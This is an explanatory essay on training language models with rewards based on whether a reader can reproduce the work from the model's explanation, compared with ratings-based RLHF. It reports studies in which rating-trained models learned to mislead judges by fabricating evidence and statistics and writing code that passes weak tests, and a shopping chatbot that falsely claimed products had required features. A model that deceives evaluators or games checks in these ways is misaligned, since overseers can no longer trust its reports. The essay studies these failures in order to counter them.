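# Training AI on whether its explanations let a human reproduce the work

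## What the proposal is, and how reproducing differs from being convinced

A reproduction reward is a proposed training signal for AI language models. The model does a piece of work and explains it, a reader tries to do the same work using the explanation, and the model's reward depends on whether the reader succeeds. The usual alternative is rated helpfulness, where people, or a second model that imitates their judgements, rate how good a response is, and the reward depends on that rating.

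Suppose a hospital gives a model five years of patient records and asks whether readmissions are rising. The model answers that they rose by 12 per cent after adjustment for the patients' increasing age, and it writes a page explaining how it reached the figure. Under rated helpfulness, an analyst at the hospital reads the page and scores it. Under a reproduction reward, she uses the page to try to get the adjusted figure from the records herself, without the model's help, and the reward depends on her result rather than her opinion of the page. If the page leaves out which readmissions the model counted, or how it grouped the ages, she will probably get a different number, and the model will get little or no reward. In a harder version of the test, she applies the method to another hospital's records, where the answer isn't 12 per cent, so she can't pass by copying the figure from the page.

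### How a reward trains a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces a response one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict a large body of existing text. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to many prompts, a procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more likely.

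*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) writes the goal in a standard form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[f(y)]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a dataset $D$, $y$ is the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $f(y)$ is the reward. Training searches for the parameters that maximize the average reward $J$. In that study $f$ scores surface features of a medical explanation, such as its length and sentence structure, so a computer can calculate the reward from the text without a patient or doctor reading it. This is an extreme case, but it illustrates well that training raises whatever $f$ measures.

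Human ratings are harder to use, because a training run needs scores for far more responses than people have time to read. Developers get round this with a reward model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model learns to give every response a score $r$ that fits their picks, commonly through the formula

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

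Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead for A means a chance of about 88 per cent. The score $r$ then replaces $f$. The reward model learns only from people's choices, so if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, as experiments suggest they sometimes do, the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

A reproduction reward keeps the equation for $J$ but changes $f$. The value of $f$ can no longer be determined from the text alone, because somebody has to try to reproduce the work first. The most obvious practical objection is the time this takes. Judging a page takes a few minutes, while redoing the readmission analysis might take an afternoon.

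### Believing, checking, repeating and transferring

The analyst in the example can do four different things once she has read the model's page:

- She can believe the result, and pass the 12 per cent on to her director.
- She can check it, for instance by running the model's own code on the records and comparing the output.
- She can repeat it, working through the method from the raw records until she arrives at the same figure.
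- She can apply the method to a transfer case, meaning a new problem that needs the same method but has a different answer. The second hospital's records are one.

People easily take one of these for evidence of another. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out that finding an explanation clear, feeling confident about it, or successful verification isn't enough to demonstrate understanding. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, applies a similar idea in a scale for judging what a person can do after working with AI. A person's own report that they understood earns one point out of three, a successful structured explanation of the central reasoning earns two, and only applying the method, diagnosing a fault or solving a new problem earns three.

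One of Shintani's examples shows why repeating and transferring need separate tests. In a model of how molecules bind to a target, two different sets of rates can predict the same amount bound at equilibrium, because only the ratio of the rates matters there. A student can reproduce both curves perfectly and still not see that equilibrium data can't be used to distinguish the two sets, and that binding should be measured earlier, while it is still under way. Shintani uses his scale to grade evidence about people, not to train models, and he leaves open whether his approach improves learning.

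None of the four shows that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the model's output. A method can work for the analyst even if the model didn't use it.

### A result that was easy to check and hard to find

Some of the four can also hold without the others in surprising ways, and a mathematical discovery from July 2026 shows this better than the invented hospital example. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point $(x, y, z)$ to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space locally. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every map of this kind has a polynomial inverse, which would return every point to where it started. The Jacobian conjecture is that every such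 map does.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the variables renamed, the three coordinates of the new point are

$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
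$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone with school algebra can check that the three points share an image. For instance, the last coordinate of the second point's image is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Computing the determinant by hand takes longer but is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated their computer-checked verification 20 July.

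Finding the map was harder. As Monash Lens explains in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, it is easy to write down a map that merges points or one that has a constant determinant, but hard to find a map that does both. Tao counts 1,329 coefficients in the determinant that must all be zero, against 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree, and concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the example.

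So mathematicians could check and believe the result within a day or so without knowing how it was found. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not see how anyone had found the map. In his note *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he tried to find it without AI. A former student had remarked that the last coordinate of Alpöge's map factors as $x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$, which no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can do. Van den Essen therefore fixed a simple polynomial that factors, $x + x^2y + x^3z$, as one coordinate and looked for two others, taking the simplest option at each choice and forcing the unwanted terms of the determinant to vanish one group at a time. The last unknown came out as $-\tfrac23$ and the determinant as $-\tfrac19$, and the resulting map was Alpöge's, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates.

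This counts as repeating, but van den Essen repeated the work from the bare answer, with no explanation from the model. With van den Essen as the reader, a reproduction reward would have gone to an unexplained formula. The sensible response is to measure how often the same reader succeeds without the explanation (the baseline), and to choose readers who don't have forty years of experience in the subject.

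Transfer to new cases also came quickly, some of it before the explanation. According to the timeline in Gao (2026), *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, another mathematician, Gallagher, had an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, three days before Speyer published a geometric account of why the original works. Speyer's account starts by sweeping out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a sweep like this already sends several starting points to the same destination. A change of variables then cancels the part of the determinant that would otherwise vary. Gao built on this to construct four maps in four and five dimensions, and proved that none of them is merely a three-dimensional example with extra coordinates added.

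It is unclear how much of this was human reproduction, since Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and Tao used a chatbot to confirm some of his calculations. Any real version of the reward would have to specify what help the reader may use. Someone can also redo a derivation and still lack a full explanation of it. In his post, Tao rebuilds the counterexample from the multiplication of simple polynomials and verifies every step, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why one of the steps works.

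### Research that few people can follow

The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a much longer result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no paper in ordinary language came with it.

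Mathematicians have started writing explanations themselves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists machine checks that all passed, alongside a guide for human readers that he is writing with several AI models. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 25 November, a group that included Anthropic staff posted a much shorter Lean proof, but it is still about 76,000 lines of code. The proof was checked within days, but people still could not reproduce the argument by hand. Human experts did unpack an AI proof of a related statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) presents this as an exception among recent AI proofs.

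In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter describes the general risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. He starts from chess, where players trust engines whose moves they can't fully explain, because the engines win. The rules of chess stay fixed, but a strong enough scientific system could change the concepts that scientists think in, and its findings would still have to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before they helped anyone. Carter fears that discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret. One remedy he proposes is to build systems that specialise in explaining discoveries to human researchers.

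Carter argues largely by analogy, and he doesn't say how to tell whether such a system explains well. A reproduction reward is one possible test. He also overstates his case when he writes that nobody can deploy a discovery that nobody can interpret. His own example of metformin suggests otherwise, since millions of people have taken this diabetes drug for over 70 years while its mechanism remains partly unknown. He does note that a long chain of human experiments lay behind the drug. Zhu and colleagues seem to have a stronger argument. They argue that even where AI finds and corrects errors better than people do, people need some understanding to decide what to work on next and to agree on priorities, and many will want to understand for its own sake.

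The problem isn't limited to long proofs. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) that leading models overuse constructions that slow readers down, such as rare word sequences and verbs made out of nouns. They suspect that the training goals are the cause. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) quotes them as saying that AI text is increasingly optimised for maths, code and reasoning, which favour dense information over successful communication.

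### Which parts people have tried

Several pieces of the proposal already exist, mostly in isolation. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether people can learn ideas from a machine that plays better than they do. She had grandmasters study concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles, and their puzzle performance improved, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. This was a demanding test of what people could do after being taught. But the puzzles came with no written explanation, and Kim did not use the grandmasters' scores as a reward to train a model.

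Researchers have trained AI tutors with feedback from simulated readers, which are language models that stand in for people. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a tutor whose reward comes from a simulated student trained on records of real students' behaviour. Expert raters judged this tutor more accurate and more personalised than tutors trained with a cruder simulator or without reinforcement learning. The result is encouraging, but expert ratings don't directly measure whether students learned. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited the research on such systems. They found that AI tutors can improve human learning under the right conditions, but that there is little evidence on learning gains and even less on transfer.

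There appears to be no published trial of the complete version, in which human readers attempt the work and the model is trained on whether they succeed, and there is certainly no well-known trial comparing it with training on ratings. Someone may still have tried it, since the tutoring literature is large and AI companies don't publish everything they train on. The time required is probably much of the reason. A training run can use many thousands of scored responses, and if each score takes a reader an afternoon, developers have an obvious motive to use a simulated reader or ask people for ratings instead.

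## Why training on ratings can reward persuasion

The analyst at the hospital rates the model's page as soon as she finishes reading it, before she knows whether the 12 per cent is right. A model can earn a better rating by being right more often or by writing pages that she finds harder to fault, and the reward is the same either way.

### Correctness, approval and the proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that people easily run together. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings.) In the hospital example they are:

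- Correctness, written $R^*$: whether readmissions really rose by 12 per cent, as several experts with unlimited time would judge it.
- Human approval, $R^{\text{human}}$: whether the analyst accepts the figure after the few minutes she has.
- The learned proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$: the score that a reward model gives the page, having learned from judgements like hers.

Developers want correctness but train on the proxy, which inherits the analyst's weaknesses, such as a tendency to trust pages full of statistics. Reward models also have faults of their own, such as sometimes giving high scores to text that no person would like, but these do less harm because people notice the bad output and reject it. Wen and colleagues were looking for bad output that scores well on the proxy and that people also fail to reject.

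A toy calculation shows how selecting for ratings widens the gap. Suppose the responses a model could give to a prompt differ in correctness, $q$, and in how convincing they are for reasons unrelated to correctness, $e$, and that the rating is $r = q + e$. If $q$ and $e$ vary independently around zero on bell curves with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected correctness of a response with rating $r$ is

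$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r$$

If correctness and persuasiveness have equal variances, a response rated two points above average is on average only one point more correct. If the model can't become much more correct, perhaps because the problem is too hard or it lacks the information, the variance in correctness, $\sigma_q^2$, is close to zero and nearly all of the extra rating comes from persuasion.

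In this toy version, correctness never falls, but it rises more slowly than the ratings suggest. Real training can have worse results, because raters sometimes mark down honest hesitation. But true claims are often easier to argue for than false ones, contrary to the assumption of independence. The net effect depends on the task, so it has to be measured.

### An experiment with small models

Wen and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. They tried two reward models for the question-answering task. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two responses. The other was trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of argument the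 model had to write. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. This imitated the human judges in a pilot, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval went up, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

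| Set-up | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges hadn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

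The tactics are probably the most useful part of the study. Before training, the question-answering model often revealed that it was wrong, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support it, and invented evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The incorrect programs passed the three to five tests that judges typically wrote, even when they failed most of the official ones. They also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on running tests, which training had taught the model to pass. Nobody in the study had to rebuild or extend these programs, which the tangled code would have made harder.

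Part of this result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the training software cut each passage off after a few hundred words. Using another model to check, they estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to $\sigma_q^2$ close to zero. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified correct answers, so persuasion was about the only thing left to improve. Wen replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

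They then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups (the questions with the general reward model), using a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. They didn't repeat the human judging. They also found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming set-up, but they didn't retrain that model.

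People in Wen's study did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the question-answering results are better read as showing what happens when a model can't earn reward by being right than as an estimate of how often ordinary training produces deception. The programming result seems more reliable to me, although cut-off problems may have affected it too. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

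### Rating the advice after seeing the consequences

If the problem is that people rate too early, one remedy is to have them rate later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with chatbots that give advice. In the main task, a shopper chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. If the shopper buys a suitable product, the true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is at most 1. The utility is −1 if the shopper buys an unsuitable product and 0 if they buy nothing.

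A shopper who rates the conversation straight away is really rating a prediction. Simplifying their notation, let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the actual state of the world (which televisions have which features), and $U(s, z)$ the utility that results when a shopper in state $z$ acts in world $s$. The two kinds of rating then estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s, z)]$$

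where $b$ is what the shopper believes about the world and $P$ is a simulator's estimate of it. The chatbot's words change $z$, and $z$ changes $b$, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value simply by making the shopper optimistic. It can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the shopper does. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, provided that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

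During training, a larger language model played the shopper, simulated what happened after the purchase and gave the ratings. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said none did. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

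| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were about equally good. The models were small, and the shopping task creates an unusually direct incentive to lie. But the chatbot became misleading even though, unlike in Wen's question-answering experiment, it had all the information it needed to be honest.

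Hindsight ratings are about halfway to a reproduction reward. Both depend on something that happens after the reading, which the model can't change just by sounding persuasive. But with hindsight ratings the shopper still gives an opinion, and the outcome tests the advice rather than the explanation. A chatbot that said "buy the second one", without reasons, could score very well. At the hospital, the equivalent would be to let the analyst rate the page again after an auditor had confirmed or corrected the 12 per cent. She would mark down a wrong figure, but she might be happy with a right one that she had no idea how to obtain. The method also covers only the consequences that are revealed to the rater. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their ratings would not have penalised a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

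### What people say they learned and what they can do

Several experiments have measured both people's opinions and their performance without training a model on either. The results are evidence about whether a rating of an explanation could replace a test of the reader.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten invented cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then took a test of ten more. A third got no explanation with the answers. A third got what the researchers call placebic explanations, which sound explanatory but add nothing, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest got actionable explanations, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger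 monthly payments.

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 years for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction ratings can therefore miss differences in how much explanations help, though this is somewhat less surprising here because two of the three satisfaction questions asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. The researchers also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand, but could establish neither a difference between the groups nor the absence of one. A developer might do somewhat better by asking raters about understanding instead of enjoyment.

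Students sometimes give higher ratings to teaching that teaches them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students at Harvard either to a polished lecture or to a class where they worked through the same material themselves, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers argued that a fluent lecture makes the material feel easy, while students took the effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning badly. Training an AI tutor with those students' impressions as the reward would have pushed it towards lecturing.

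In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) found a similar pattern with chatbots. They asked 85 participants, mostly students, to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle using either an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded it at 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. Users of a version that asked them to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36.

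However, the grades differed significantly across the four groups only for the puzzle, not for the concept. On the puzzle, users of a chatbot that gave guided hints clearly outperformed users of the ordinary one. The paper also makes the overconfidence look greater than it was by comparing the self-rating of 4.65, from the concept task, with a grade of 1.40 out of 4 from the puzzle. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted their chatbot and how good it was to use, and neither rating differed significantly between the four versions. This result gets less attention in the paper, but it is probably more informative for a developer choosing a reward, because training on those ratings would have given almost no signal for preferring one version over another, even though the puzzle grades differed.

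These tasks took minutes. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a much longer test, using proposals for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. This time, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Neither group knew whether a person or a model had written each idea.

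After execution, the average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.38 to 3.41 out of 10, and that of the human ideas from 4.60 to 3.97. Scores for expected effectiveness hardly changed for the human ideas but fell by almost two points for the AI ideas. The fall was significantly larger for AI ideas on every measure used in both rounds. With one average score per idea, the final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the results don't show that the human ideas turned out better. Scores before and after execution also correlated only weakly in most cases, so the first round of ratings was a poor guide to which ideas would work. The reviewers' comments suggest this was because, before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, with results to look at, they noticed missing baselines and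 high running costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model now, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It is still more useful as evidence about ratings, because the judges were experts with plenty of time. It also comes closer to testing reproduction than the shopping study, because somebody had to do the work from a written description. One participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method themselves, and the researchers excluded that project. A reproduction reward would have counted it as a failure. The final scores were still ratings, though, and an idea that was easy to carry out could score badly because it didn't work.

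### How persuasive current models are

Rewarding persuasion matters more if models are good at it, and they are now better than expert humans, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In most of the experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Among people who started out opposed, 48 per cent ended up in support after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

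The models were more persuasive than the debaters largely because they made more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers held them to the length and speed of human messages, that fell to about 12 and their advantage disappeared. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up. False claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones were. A developer who asked raters "did you learn something from this?" could therefore reward models for making more claims.

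The evidence on whether persuasive models are less accurate is more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, covered 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. One of its experiments resembles training on ratings quite closely. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot then produced at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies in the study, but it reduced accuracy more. Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made accurate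 claims only 62 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent under the others.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. More likely, pressure to persuade leads models to make more claims, some of the extra claims are wrong, and readers don't penalise the errors. If so, the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Consistent with this, some models in the 2026 study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

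These findings don't transfer directly to the analyst and her page, because the researchers told the models to persuade, the topics were political, and most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered a later survey, the effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points a median of ten months later. But a rater gives her score straight after reading, when the effect is largest.

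### The case for ratings

The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from the re-examination of Wen's study. Once the model and the reward model could both see the full passages, a reward learned from ordinary users' preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though nobody had told the reward model which answers were right. People tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, and a reward model can learn that preference. The shopping study also supports ratings, because people's immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, though not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that ratings can be a decent measure until a model is trained to maximise them.

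In the Social Security study, people who felt better prepared by the practice section made smaller errors on the test, with a moderate correlation of about 0.39. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants saw their errors during the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so they may have based their answers on their scores.

Ratings can also be used for tasks that have no result to reproduce. A letter of condolence has no correct answer, and a person reading it is the best judge of whether it is kind enough. Even when there is a result, the analyst's rating can reflect a problem that her attempt at reproduction would miss. If her director wanted to know about readmissions within 30 days and the model described perfectly how to calculate them within 90, she could reproduce the figure exactly and would still be right to give the page a low rating.

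Having people reproduce work can also cost far more than having them rate it. Si and colleagues paid reviewers \$50 for a review that took just under an hour on average. They paid the people who carried out the ideas \$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus, or about \$2,660 for an average project before computing costs. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot for each of their tasks. At Si and colleagues' rates, 10,000 research projects would cost \$500,000 to review and nearly \$27 million to carry out. Most work is quicker to redo than a research project, but the difference is large enough that a developer would need good evidence of a benefit before paying people to reproduce work.

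## How a reproduction reward is calculated

The cost of the reward depends on how many people have to try to reproduce the work. That number depends on how the developer calculates the reward from their attempts.

### One training episode

An episode is one round of training, from the task to the reward. At the hospital it would go like this:

1. The model analyses the readmission records and arrives at 12 per cent.
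2. It writes a page explaining how it got there.
3. An analyst uses the page to try to get the figure from the records. She comes from a pool of analysts whose baseline, their success rate without the page, the developer has already measured.
4. The developer scores her result. Somebody has to decide beforehand how close is close enough, since 12.3 per cent could come from rounding or from a different way of adjusting for age.
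5. An algorithm updates the model according to the score.

Developers often use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the last step. The model writes a group of explanations of the same task, for instance eight. The algorithm then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, ran episodes much like this one, but with a simulated reader. Their model tutors a small language model, the student, through a maths problem in a conversation of up to 22 turns. The tutor isn't given the solution, so it has to solve the problem itself. Before any tutoring, the researchers measured the student's success rate over 16 attempts at a transfer case. After the conversation, the student attempts the same case another 16 times, and the tutor's reward depends on the improvement,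 reduced for long replies and long private reasoning. A tutor that says something false or hands over the solution gets a fixed penalty instead, however well the student does. The penalty for handing over the solution is meant to prevent answer leakage, where an explanation raises success by giving the answer away.

The length of an episode limits what a model can learn from it. The largest tutor learned to ask students to justify their reasoning in 22 per cent of its moves, up from 9. But it stopped asking them to work independently, probably because the benefits of independent practice appear over several problems and each episode covered only one. A hospital that wants its analysts to be able to repeat the calculation next year would have to test them then, or at least use records similar to next year's.

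### Why the score subtracts a baseline

Some analysts would get the right figure without the page, just as van den Essen found the Jacobian counterexample without an explanation, so the reward should count only the improvement. The usual way to measure it comes from physics teaching. If $b$ is the baseline and $p$ is the success rate with the explanation, the normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

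The normalised gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in total, whose average scores before the course ranged from 18 to 71 per cent. Final scores were a poor way to compare the courses, because classes that started ahead tended to finish ahead (a correlation of 0.55 with the starting score). The plain difference between the two scores favoured classes that started low, because they had more room to improve (a correlation of −0.49). The normalised gain had almost no correlation with the starting score, at 0.02. It averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in those where students worked actively and got immediate feedback. The formula doesn't guarantee a near-zero correlation, so a developer would need to check that it also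 holds for readers of explanations.

An invented example shows how the gain can disagree with ratings. Suppose 20 out of every 100 analysts can get the readmission figure without help, and the model writes two explanations:

| | Average rating (out of 5) | Success without explanation | Success with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
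| Explanation B | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

Of the 80 analysts who would have failed, A helps 10 succeed and B helps 50, assuming neither explanation confuses anyone who would have succeeded. Training on ratings would favour explanations like A, while training on the gain would favour explanations like B. Real ratings might well favour the same explanation as the gain most of the time.

The formula can produce very large negative values when the baseline is high. If 90 per cent of readers succeed unaided and a confusing explanation lowers that to 50 per cent, the gain is −4, and one such result could outweigh many ordinary ones. Macina and colleagues avoid this by using the plain difference, here −0.4, whenever success falls. They also discard problems that the student nearly always or almost never solves. With these rules, training raised their largest tutor's average gain from 0.22 to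 0.29 on 494 problems that it hadn't trained on.

The baseline $b$ often makes no difference within a group of explanations. If equally able readers attempt the same task each time, $b$ is constant, so it can't change which explanation scores highest, and GRPO's rescaling cancels it out. The baseline matters when the readers or the tasks differ. Human readers usually will differ, because an analyst who has worked through explanation A can't come fresh to explanation B. Each explanation therefore needs its own analysts, and B could score higher just because its analysts were more able.

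Developers could measure each analyst's baseline by having her try the task before she sees the page. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Many were right the first time because they assumed that the model would answer as it had before. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation. Comparing averages from separate groups could have hidden these changes. But an analyst who has already spent an afternoon on the records will probably do better the second time even if the page is useless, so a separate group without the page seems safer for long tasks.

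### Four choices in designing the test

Two developers could use the same formula and still reward very different explanations, depending on how they set up the reader's attempt.

The developer has to choose what counts as the right result. If the analyst passes by reaching the model's own figure of 12 per cent, nobody needs to know the true figure, so the developer can use the reward on new research. But if the model counted some readmissions twice and described this clearly, she will repeat the mistake and the model will get full reward. An independent standard, such as a figure from a careful audit, would expose the error and make a persuasive wrong answer less likely to be rewarded. But it restricts training to problems that somebody has solved or can solve. When people are predicting a model's behaviour, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the model's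 own answer is the only sensible standard.

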